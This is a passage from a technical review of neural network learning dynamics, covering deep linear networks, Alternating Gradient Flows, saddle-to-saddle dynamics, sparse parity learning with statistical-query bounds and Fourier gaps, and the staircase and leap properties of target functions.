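where SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties is just large enough to stand out in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, where the left side is about 1.26.

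### A mode is not a neuron

A trained deep linear network generally has no single "animal" neuron, though the table above might suggest one. Each mode uses a direction in the space of hidden activity, and small random starting weights make this direction random. In a layer of 100 neurons, the direction's component along a typical neuron is about a tenth of its length, and each neuron responds to a mixture of all the modes. Removing one neuron weakens each mode by about 1% on average.

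The task favours no particular set of directions in the hidden layer, because rotating the hidden activity and applying the opposite rotation to the output weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The rotation changes the responses of individual neurons but not the similarity between two items' hidden representations, which equals the sum, over all modes, of a times the two items' values in v. A researcher looking at one neuron at a time would find no clear features, although the layer as a whole represents the animal–plant distinction exactly. A nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately removes most of this freedom to rotate, so individual neurons can matter more in nonlinear networks.

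### Alternating Gradient Flows

The plateaus in the two-mode example occur near saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Setting all the weights to zero gives one saddle point, and learning only the strong mode gives another. Training from small weights often passes close to a series of them, which theorists call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013 that in linear networks, every point of zero gradient is either a saddle or a best possible solution, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the best solution contains only the strongest modes.

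Alternating Gradient Flows, a theory by Kunin and colleagues, extends this account to two-layer networks with nonlinear neurons. In this theory, a neuron is dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once they are large enough to affect the output. All neurons start dormant, and two steps then repeat.

In the first step, the active neurons stay fixed, and so does the residual. Each dormant neuron moves independently toward higher utility, which is the average product of its output and the residual. Treat the neuron's input and output weights as one vector. Its length n and its direction change at different speeds:

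speed of turning ∝ n^(κ−2)

speed of growth = ηκn^(κ−1) × utility of the direction

η is the learning rate, and κ is the number of weights that multiply together in the neuron's output, which is 2 for linear and ReLU neurons and 3 for neurons that square their input. For κ = 2, η = 1 and n = 0.001, the direction turns at full speed, while the length grows by only 0.002 times the utility per unit of time. The neuron can therefore turn a long way toward a useful direction before it noticeably affects the output.

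A neuron becomes active when its length reaches 1. For κ = 2, this happens when ηκ times its utility, summed over time, reaches ln(1/n₀), where n₀ is its starting length. This threshold is 6.9 for a neuron that starts at 0.001 and 6.2 for one that starts at 0.002, so a larger starting length has little effect compared with a better direction. For κ = 3, the threshold is 1/n₀ − 1, which is 999 for the smaller neuron and 499 for the larger. With equal utility, the larger neuron activates in about half the time.

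Once a neuron is active, the second step begins. All the active neurons adjust together, lowering the loss until they reach a minimum. An active neuron can become dormant again if this adjustment brings its weights back toward zero. The residual has now changed, which gives the dormant neurons a new utility to increase. The first step then starts again, with the dormant neurons continuing from the directions and lengths they have already reached. The process ends when no dormant neurons are left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

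In the two-mode example, the dormant parts of the network initially align with the mode whose singular value is 4. After the network has learned that mode, only the other mode remains in the residual. Because the hidden layer can be rotated freely, Kunin and colleagues had to apply the theory here to directions rather than individual neurons.

### What is proved

Kunin and colleagues proved that, for diagonal linear networks, the theory gives the exact sequence and timing of the drops as the starting weights approach zero. In these simple networks, each input xᵢ has its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ. The proof shows that the theory matches an earlier algorithm that Pesme and Flammarion developed and proved correct for this case.

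For fully connected linear networks, the corresponding claim is a conjecture that the network learns one mode at a time, in a particular order and at particular times, even when the inputs are correlated. Simulations agree well with it. The theory also closely matched simulations of attention-only linear transformers and of modular addition networks, whose features are waves of different frequencies. For those networks, some of the predicted times are only lower bounds, because the calculation assumes that neurons align instantly.

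Other researchers have since proved parts of this picture in other models. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) proves that components activate one after another in a model that fits a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. After each drop in the loss, the components that haven't yet activated continue on their original schedule. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how the weights in a broad class of deep networks settle on a direction early in training, while they are still small.

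There is no general proof that gradient descent follows the two steps, and the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer. In practice, loss curves often look smooth. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small drops, which is possible but hard to test on a large network.

### Convolutional and attention networks

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) asked why plateaus also appear in other architectures. They treated a layer as a sum of units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters applied at every position in an image) or attention heads (parallel attention mechanisms within a layer).

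Their explanation starts from the best solution for a network with few units. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero doesn't change the output or the gradients of the existing weights. In many architectures the new unit's own gradient is also zero, so the smaller network's solution is a point of zero gradient in the larger one. This point is usually a saddle, because the new unit's weights could grow and lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some simple arrangements, such as two units with identical weights, persist during training. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for some time, then start to use one more unit and move toward the next saddle.

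Each plateau then corresponds to a solution that a smaller network could represent. From one plateau to the next, a linear network learns more modes, a ReLU network learns a function with more kinks, and an attention network uses more heads. But nobody has shown that these solutions are the only points of zero gradient, so a plateau doesn't prove that a network is using fewer units than it has.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the separation between stages can have two causes. In linear networks, it comes from the data. All the units grow fastest in the direction of the strongest mode. By the time their weights in that direction reach a size of about 1, their weights in the direction of the second mode are about ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where ε is the starting size and s₁ and s₂ are the singular values of the two modes. For ε = 0.001 and singular values of 4 and 1, this is 0.006. For singular values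 of 4 and 3, it is 0.18, and the stages overlap.

In networks with κ = 3, the separation comes from the starting weights. In the simplest example, two weights start at 0.001 and 0.0009, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one is still at about 0.009. If each grew at a rate equal to its size, as in the linear case, the smaller one would be at 0.9. With squared growth, a feature therefore ends up in a single unit instead of being spread across many, as it is in the linear case.

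Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions based on this distinction in simulations. Adding more heads to a linear attention network shortened the plateaus because the largest starting weights were then closer together, but widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau except the initial one in the linear network, but not in the attention network.

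Small starting weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning in stages. A linear network with large starting weights confined to a few directions skipped the initial plateau but still learned in stages. Tanh networks with small starting weights begin training like linear ones, but then usually don't move from saddle to saddle, because tanh neurons with proportional weights don't act together as a single neuron. The results on saddles and persistent arrangements apply to deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves from one saddle to the next covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture supported by simulations.

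### Which ReLU neurons grow

In a ReLU network, several neurons often turn toward the same useful direction, but some end up with much larger weights than others. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, analysed this in networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, while the errors are still roughly constant, the product of the lengths of a neuron's input and output weights grows approximately as

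e^(λg cos(δ)t)

where λ is the learning rate, g measures the strength of the training signal and δ is the angle between the neuron's input weights and the direction it is turning toward. Suppose that cos δ stays at 0.9 for one neuron and 0.6 for another. By the time the better-aligned neuron has grown a thousandfold, the other has grown only a hundredfold. The large neurons then reduce the error, which weakens the training signal for the rest, so the smaller neurons usually don't catch up.

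Pinson tested this with 250 hidden neurons and 200 greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With very small starting weights, the neurons' starting angles predicted fairly well which would end up with the largest weights. Many neurons had become nearly parallel, and merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With starting weights of a more usual size, the angles were still informative, but merging neurons changed the loss. The effect was even weaker with 2,000 photographs.

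The result helps explain the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large network contains a much smaller one that performs about as well when trained alone from the same starting weights. In Pinson's account, the smaller network consists of the neurons that started close to a useful direction. But the starting weights don't fully determine the outcome, because groups of neurons that respond to different inputs learn at different speeds, and the useful directions can change once the loss begins to fall.

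How a neuron learns depends on the balance between its input and output weights as well as on its direction. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged, but changes how it learns. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proved for a specific nonlinear model that this balance can determine whether one neuron or many learn a feature. The networks Wang constructed start with the same features and predictions and end with the same predictions, but differ in their initial balance. In one network, all the neurons share the learned feature, while in another, one neuron learns it and the contributions of all the others vanish.

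Neurons can also gather around shared directions when the starting weights are large. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a network with large starting weights fitted four training points within a few hundred updates. With weight decay, its neurons gathered into two main groups of directions long after the training loss had become low, but they stayed scattered without it.

### Other learning rules

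All these results assume gradient descent. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) tested whether other learning rules would produce the same representations. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden neurons on a larger plants-and-animals dataset of eight items and 15 properties. Each item again had its own input neuron, so any similarity between items in the hidden layer had to come from the properties.

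The learning rule depended on the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer and on the amount of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, whether or not this reduces the error. With vanishingly weak feedback and no Hebbian learning, the rule was gradient descent. Other settings gave several rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain, including contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity when it produces its own output with its activity when it is given the correct output.

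Many of the rules reached zero training error, but not all of them produced the same hidden representations. Rules close to gradient descent, including contrastive Hebbian learning, learned broad categories before narrow ones and made temporary mistakes like the flying salmon. Strong negative feedback made the network learn all but the finest distinctions at about the same time. As feedback went from negative to positive, the emphasis of the final representation shifted from the difference between animals and plants to finer differences, such as oak versus pine. With strong Hebbian learning, the network learned quickly, much like a shallow one, and its hidden layer did not reflect the categories at all.

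These differences affected how the networks generalised. Cao and colleagues taught each network that an oak has some new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output neuron. The network trained by gradient descent extended the property to other items according to how closely related they were to the oak. The network trained with strong positive feedback and slightly negative Hebbian learning did not generalise according to the categories, even at the end of training.

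The inputs put Hebbian learning at a disadvantage, since it picks up patterns in the inputs and these contained none. Cao and colleagues accept that Hebbian learning could learn broad categories first if the inputs had a similar hierarchy. Their experiment still shows that the task and architecture don't determine the hidden representation on their own, because networks that differed only in their learning rule fitted the same data perfectly with different representations.

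## Sparse parity: finding a few relevant inputs among many

A deep linear network learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, but in the sparse parity task no single input correlates with the output. Each example is a list of n independent bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the learner isn't given their positions. With k = 2 this is XOR again, since the product is −1 exactly when the two bits differ. The difference is that the input now also contains n − 2 irrelevant bits.

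Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃. Knowing x₁ and x₂ doesn't help to predict it, because x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and flipping it flips the label. The same goes for any set of bits that leaves out even one relevant bit. If a learner guesses a set of bits, the correlation between the product of those bits and the label is 1 when the guess is exactly right and 0 otherwise, even if two of the three bits are correct. Unlike a staircase function, a parity has no easier terms that a network can learn first.

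The task needs very little data in principle. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples are usually enough. Finding the right set is harder. If every label is correct, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of linear equations, finds it quickly, because a parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. If some labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and computer scientists believe that no algorithm does much better than trying all the sets.

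### Why fixed features and rough averages fall short

The 19,600 parities are uncorrelated, so as functions they are all perpendicular. A learner with D fixed features can only produce functions in a D-dimensional space, which can't come close to many perpendicular directions at once. Averaged over all the parities, 1,000 fixed features can explain at most 1,000/19,600 of the label's variance, or about 5%. A kernel with infinitely many features avoids this limit, but Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that no fixed kernel, including the neural tangent kernel, can reach a low squared error on this task unless the number of examples grows at least like n^k.

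Learners that change their features also face a limit, which comes from the theory of statistical queries. A statistical-query learner chooses functions of the input and label and receives only their averages, not individual examples. Each average may be off by up to τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this description because each component of the gradient is an average, which a batch of B examples estimates to within about 1/√B.

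Because the parities are perpendicular, a single query can detect at most about 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the answer could be the same as if the labels were random. With τ = 0.1, each query can detect at most about 100 of the 19,600 parities, so a learner needs at least about 196 queries to cover them all. In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least proportional to n^k.

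This bound has two weaknesses. It allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors in a real gradient are random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which doesn't explain why networks struggle with a particular one, such as the product of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses both weaknesses for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and random noise in each step. It proves that for any fixed parity, the number of steps needed to make real progress grows exponentially with k. A network with k + 1 hidden neurons can represent the parity exactly, so the difficulty is in training. But the constants are so large that, for a run of 1,000 steps, the theorem gives no guarantee for parities of about 120 bits or fewer. It therefore doesn't settle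 the question for sparse parities.

Bad local minima don't have to be the obstacle either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, for a different model, a tree of small tensors, no bad local minima of a certain kind block the way to the parity of all n bits. From some points, a descending path exists, but every such path is extremely flat at the start, and this start gets flatter as n grows.

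### How the first gradient singles out the relevant bits

For small k, networks do learn the task, and Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explained how. They start the network with an output of zero, by pairing each neuron with a twin that has the opposite output weight. The residual is then simply the label y. For a ReLU neuron with an output weight of 1, the gradient formula from the start of this report gives the step in input weight i:

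average over x of [ y · xᵢ · (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not) ]

Multiplying y by xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ² = 1, and a product of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. If all the neuron's input weights are equal and n is odd, the neuron is active exactly when most of the bits are +1. The step is then half the correlation between the majority vote of all n bits and a product of k − 1 or k + 1 of them. Such correlations are called Fourier coefficients of the majority function, and a coefficient's order is the number of bits in the product.

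When n = 11 and k = 2, the coefficient for a relevant bit is the correlation between the majority and the other relevant bit. Flipping that other bit changes the majority only if the remaining ten bits are split five to five, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, so the coefficient is 252/1024, or about 0.246. For an irrelevant bit, the coefficient is the correlation between the majority and the product of three bits, the irrelevant bit and the two relevant ones. Some arrangements of the other eight bits give a positive correlation and others a negative one, and these nearly cancel, leaving −28/1024, or about −0.027. The first coefficient is nine times as large in size, so the weights on the two relevant bits change nine times as much as the rest.

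Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. A network can use it only if the batch is large enough for the gap to stand out from sampling noise. The exact formula for the coefficients, which Barak and colleagues take from the mathematics of Boolean functions, gives these values:

| n | k | Step on a relevant bit | Step on an irrelevant bit | Examples for a gap of five times the noise |
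|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0.123 | 0.014 | about 1,000 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 4,000 |
| 51 | 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 11 million |

(The steps are shown without their signs.) For fixed k, the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples grows like n^(k−1).

A single ReLU neuron can't compute a parity, but a few can once their weights pick out the relevant bits. With random starting weights of +1 or −1, the coefficients differ between neurons only in sign. In some neurons the signs agree on all the relevant bits, and after a large first step these neurons respond almost entirely to the sum of those bits, which determines the label. With k = 2, the label is +1 when the sum is 2 or −2 and −1 when it is 0. ReLU neurons with different biases together can produce this pattern, much as in the XOR network built by hand. The only remaining step is to fit the output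 weights, which is a convex problem.

Barak and colleagues used this to prove that gradient descent learns any parity with even k, using a number of neurons that depends on k but not on n. The proof requires starting weights of exactly ±1 and batches of about n^k examples. Odd k causes a problem because flipping every bit flips the majority, which makes all its even-order coefficients zero. Without suitable biases, the neuron then gets no signal from either the relevant or the irrelevant bits.

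### Random search or steady progress

The experiments cover much more than the proof. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations with n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4, drawing fresh examples at every step. These included ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons and even single neurons with a wave-shaped nonlinearity. For every combination of batch size (from 1 to 1,024), type of starting weights and loss function, the networks solved the task in under 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs with at least one learning rate. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. One ReLU network learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong, so it can't have been doing something like Gaussian elimination.

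In most of these runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Three findings suggest that this was not a random search, in which the weights wander until they happen to hit on the right set of bits, although the loss curve resembles one. First, a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so about 1% of runs should finish within the first hundredth of the average time. Barak and colleagues recorded a million convergence times, so they should have seen about 10,000 such runs, but they found no successes near the start. Second, runs that shared the same starting weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time, which is hard to reconcile with luck during training. Third, a random search should speed up in proportion to the network's width, because a wider network tries more possibilities at once. Barak and colleagues tested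 widths of up to three million neurons, and beyond a certain width the training time stopped falling.

The Fourier gap predicts steady progress instead. Each weight moves partly at random because the examples vary, but the weights on relevant bits also drift in a constant direction. After t steps, a random walk with steps of size 1 has moved about √t, while a drift of 0.01 per step has added 0.01t. After 100 steps, the random walk has moved about 10 and the drift has added only 1, so the noise hides the drift. The two are equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million the drift is ten times larger. The loss falls only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

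Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on random labels. This is good evidence against blind search, but weaker evidence for the exact mechanism in the proof, which treats the weights as nearly stationary while the signal builds up. In experiments with sinusoidal neurons, the Fourier gap grew during training, which the theory doesn't explain. Training times also rose faster than the expected power of n on larger problems, and Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift from their starting point before the signal is clear.

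They could prove that a plateau occurs in a simpler network, which multiplies together k linear functions. Each function has its own block of inputs, with one relevant bit per block. The relevant weight in each block grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. For k ≥ 3, all of them grow slowly at first and then very fast, like the units with κ = 3 in the previous section. When n is large, the error stays above 49% for almost all of the training time, where 50% is chance.

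### Trading width for data

Edelman and colleagues rewrote the statistical-query bound to include all the resources that a training run can draw on. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their result is that for at least one parity

chance of success ≤ 2 × weights × steps × examples / (number of possible sets)

where the examples are those behind each gradient estimate. For n = 100 and k = 10 there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets. A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 10,000 weights, and if it trains for 1,000 steps with 10,000 examples, its chance of success is at most about 1%. A larger network, a longer run, more data or more attempts would each raise this limit by the same factor. Like the original bound, it assumes that the errors in the gradient are as unhelpful as possible.

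Edelman and colleagues proved that some real networks can trade width for data, which the bound alone doesn't guarantee. In their construction, each hidden neuron starts with nonzero weights on only s randomly chosen inputs. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 starts with all four relevant bits among its 20. For that neuron, the problem has 20 bits instead of 100. The number of examples needed to see the Fourier gap grows like the cube of the number of bits, so the neuron needs about 125 times fewer examples. A wide network is likely to contain a few such neurons, and they determine how much data the whole network needs. The possible trades range from a width that doesn't depend on n, with the number of examples growing like n^(k+1), to a width that grows like n^k, with the number of examples growing only a little faster than n².

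They then trained about 200,000 networks with ordinary or sparse starting weights, on fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, and with datasets far smaller than n^k. Classical bounds on generalisation predict the opposite, since a larger network can fit more wrong functions. With small datasets, some networks memorised the examples first and generalised only much later, a pattern called grokking. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) studies grokking on a parity of 3 bits out of 40 and describes it as a competition between a sparse and a dense subnetwork.

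This benefit of width is compatible with the plateau that Barak and colleagues found, because they used an unlimited supply of fresh examples. With that supply, even an ordinary neuron eventually gets enough data, and extra width mainly prevents unusually slow runs. On a small fixed dataset, only the lucky neurons have enough data, so their number matters more.

More data didn't always help. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, some narrower networks became slower or less reliable as the dataset grew. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found a similar effect in transformers on parities that involve half of the bits. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples slowed the transformers so much that they ended up less accurate, while fully connected networks improved steadily. Training longer in proportion to the dataset's size reduced the effect but didn't remove it.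 The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and were trained with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### How close training comes to the bounds

Later work brought gradient methods closer to the known lower bounds. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that about n^(k−1) examples and a number of neurons exponential in k are enough if training uses only the sign of each gradient component. This matches the statistical-query bound of n^k queries because each gradient counts as one query per input weight. Reusing examples might reduce the number needed. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) lists two conjectures, that ordinary fully connected networks need about n^(k−1) steps with fresh examples and that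 the smallest sufficient number of examples is about n^(k/2). For n = 100 and k = 4, these are a million steps and 10,000 examples.

The newest bound concerns how varied the neurons are. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, define a layer's effective width as the number of dimensions needed to approximate the responses of all its neurons. A thousand nearly identical neurons have an effective width of about one. For networks whose starting input weights are all positive or zero, they derived the relation

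effective width × examples ≈ n^(k−1)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 100 and k = 3, the product is 10,000, so a layer with an effective width of 10 needs about 1,000 examples before the gradient reveals anything about the target, and one with an effective width of 100 needs about 100. Once the network knows the relevant bits, it needs only about k neurons to compute the parity. Much of the initial variety is therefore useful for finding the solution and unnecessary afterwards.

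When the starting weights have mixed signs, the proven lower bound is weaker by a factor of n, but Singh and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training follows the stronger bound. The relation also assumes that evidence from successive examples adds up as if the hidden layer did not change. Their experiments with k = 3 are consistent with the predicted n² growth, but n ranged only from 5 to 11, which is too narrow to rule out other powers of n.

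The experiments also showed a drawback of variety. Past a certain effective width, networks fitted their training examples sooner but didn't generalise any sooner. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output weights fit the examples so quickly that little residual error is left to change the hidden neurons. If so, a network with enough fixed features can memorise its dataset before it finds the relevant bits.

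### Self-reinforcing selection of inputs

The Fourier gap explains how a neuron first becomes more sensitive to the relevant bits, but not why only a few neurons end up strongly aligned with the target parity. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* examines this with a parity of 4 bits out of 35 and ReLU networks of 512 neurons, trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. No neuron had learned the target after training on 100 examples, but a few had aligned with it strongly after training on 1,000. The change happens abruptly at a critical number of examples in between, whereas the corresponding kernel method improves only gradually as examples are added.

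The theory explains the jump as a shift in the balance between two forces. Weight decay and noise keep a neuron's weights small and spread evenly over all the inputs, while the data push the weights to concentrate on the relevant inputs. Below the critical number of examples, the even spread is the only stable solution. Above it, the even spread becomes unstable, and any slightly larger weights on the relevant inputs grow.

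This theory predicts roughly when learning starts but greatly underestimates how much the error falls afterwards. Like other mean-field theories, it treats the neurons as interchangeable, so they all align to a similar, modest degree. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the target, and their weights on the four relevant bits were much larger than on the other 31. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop like Pinson's race between neurons, except that it also determines which inputs the winning neurons use. Larger updates on the relevant bits further improve a winning neuron's alignment, while weight decay keeps the other neurons small.

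The extended theory includes this effect without tracking all the interactions between neurons. It lets the typical size of the weights differ from input to input and adjusts it to the solution. If the weights on one input grow, the penalty on that input falls, so they can grow further. With this change, the predictions closely matched the networks' test error across many dataset sizes and noise levels. They also reproduced a range in which a moderate amount of noise reduced the number of examples needed.

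In the original theory, the highest noise level at which the network can still learn falls as the total number of inputs grows. In the extended theory, it depends only on k, provided that the weights already slightly favor the relevant inputs. The initial search must produce that preference, and the statistical-query bounds show how hard this can be. The theory describes only the end state of training, so it supports the feedback loop indirectly, by matching the lopsided weights that such a loop would produce.

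## Staircase functions: how simple features lead to harder ones

A parity is much easier to learn if the target also contains some of its simpler parts. Compare two targets that depend on the same three of d random bits, each +1 or −1:

parity: x₁x₂x₃

staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A learner with fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. Gradient descent needs about d² for the parity but only about d for the staircase. With d = 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, these numbers are 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100.

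### Following the gradient

Take a neuron with an output weight of 1, small input weights and a smooth nonlinearity. While the network's output is still close to zero, the residual is the target f(x) itself, and input weight i changes at the rate

average over x of [ f(x) · xᵢ · σ′(w·x) ]

Because w·x is small, σ′(w·x) is roughly a constant plus multiples of w·x, (w·x)², and higher powers. A product of different bits averages to zero, so a term in f(x)xᵢ contributes only if the expansion contains a product of the same bits, which comes multiplied by their weights.

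For the staircase, multiplying the target by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The 1 doesn't average out, so w₁ grows from the start. Multiplying by x₂ gives x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₃. The middle term contributes in proportion to w₁, so there is a signal for x₂ as soon as the neuron responds to x₁. Multiplying by x₃ gives x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂, and the last term contributes in proportion to w₁w₂. With all the constants set to 1, the leading terms are

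dw₁/dt ≈ 1, dw₂/dt ≈ w₁, dw₃/dt ≈ w₁w₂

If the weights start at zero, this gives w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8. At t = 0.2 the weights are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002, and at t = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.008. The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger t.

For the parity alone, each weight's rate of change is approximately the product of the other two, so dw₁/dt ≈ w₂w₃. If all three start at zero, they stay at zero. In practice, weights start at about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, each relevant weight starts at about 0.1 and initially grows at a rate of about 0.01, a hundredth of the initial rate of w₁ in the staircase.

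The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lies in between. Here w₁ grows immediately, and then w₂ and w₃ both grow at the rate w₁(w₂ + w₃). They amplify each other, but neither grows if both start at exactly zero. From a small positive start they grow exponentially, so the delay is only proportional to log d.

### The merged-staircase property

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced such functions and proved that certain deep networks can learn them efficiently with an unusual training method that updates selected weights layer by layer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, asked which targets an ordinary two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. Their condition is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ satisfies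 this condition because the first four terms add one variable each and the last adds none. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables wherever it is placed.

They proved that the condition is necessary for networks that have the 1/N output multiplier and see each example once, provided the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows. In that limit, the starting weights on the relevant variables are effectively zero, and the weights on some variables stay there unless the target meets the condition.

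The condition is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are targets with special symmetries, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, so w₁ stays equal to w₂ and w₃ to w₄. The network therefore gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, though only x₁x₃ is in the target. Almost any change to the target's coefficients removes the problem. The general proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that the nonlinearity is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant variables. For P = 3, that degree is about 17 million. For simple staircases like the one above, most smooth nonlinearities work. In a simulation with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and both layers training together, a network learned the terms of a four-step staircase in order of degree, closely following the equations for the limit.

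### The cost of a leap

In a second paper, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets whose terms add several variables at once. Put the terms in the order that makes the largest number of new variables in any one term as small as possible. That number is the target's leap. Merged staircases have a leap of 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and a parity of k bits has a leap of k. They conjecture that for almost all targets of leap L, training on one fresh example per step takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1, leaving out logarithmic factors. For 100 inputs and targets with six relevant variables, this gives:

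| Target | Leap | Examples for a kernel method | Examples for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d⁵ = 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d² = 10⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d = 100 |

Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ makes the first target a million times easier for the network to learn, but no easier for the kernel method, because the difficulty for the kernel method depends only on the target's highest degree.

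The exponent L − 1 comes from the same competition between steady drift and random movement as in sparse parity. Suppose L is 3 and d is 100. The relevant weights start at 0.1 and grow at a rate equal to their square, so they need a total training time (the step size times the number of steps) of about 1/0.1 = 10 to become large. The random movement, which is about the step size times the square root of the number of steps, must not exceed 0.1. Both conditions hold with d² = 10,000 steps of size 0.001.

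Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) objected in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that XOR violates the merged-staircase property, yet two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of XOR from a number of examples proportional to d. The conjecture resolves this apparent conflict because XOR has a leap of 2, and the conjecture predicts that such targets need only d examples times logarithmic factors. The merged-staircase property therefore marks a sharp boundary in the limit where the starting weights are zero. In a real network, targets with a leap of 2 need only modestly more examples than those that satisfy the property, and the number becomes much larger only when the leap reaches 3.

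Abbe and colleagues proved the conjectured rate only for Gaussian inputs and certain nested targets, using a modified training method. In their experiments, which used ordinary training, a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs learned x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄ one term at a time, with a plateau before each group of new variables.

After finding the relevant variables, a network must still learn how they combine. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons quickly aligned its weights with the three variables but then had trouble fitting the terms. A five-layer network fitted them much faster. A two-layer network can easily represent this target, so capacity doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers left the reason open.

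### Gaussian inputs and the information exponent

With Gaussian inputs, a relevant feature can be any direction instead of a single coordinate. A single-index model is a target g(v·x) that depends on one hidden direction v, and a multi-index model depends on a few. The target's terms are now built from Hermite polynomials in z, the projection of x onto a hidden direction. These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, and the first three nonconstant ones are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z.

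The information exponent k of a single-index target is the degree of the lowest non-constant Hermite polynomial it contains. The target z³ − 3z has k = 3, but z³ has k = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z. The correlation m between a neuron's direction and v starts at about 1/√d and grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1), so a higher exponent means a weaker initial signal.

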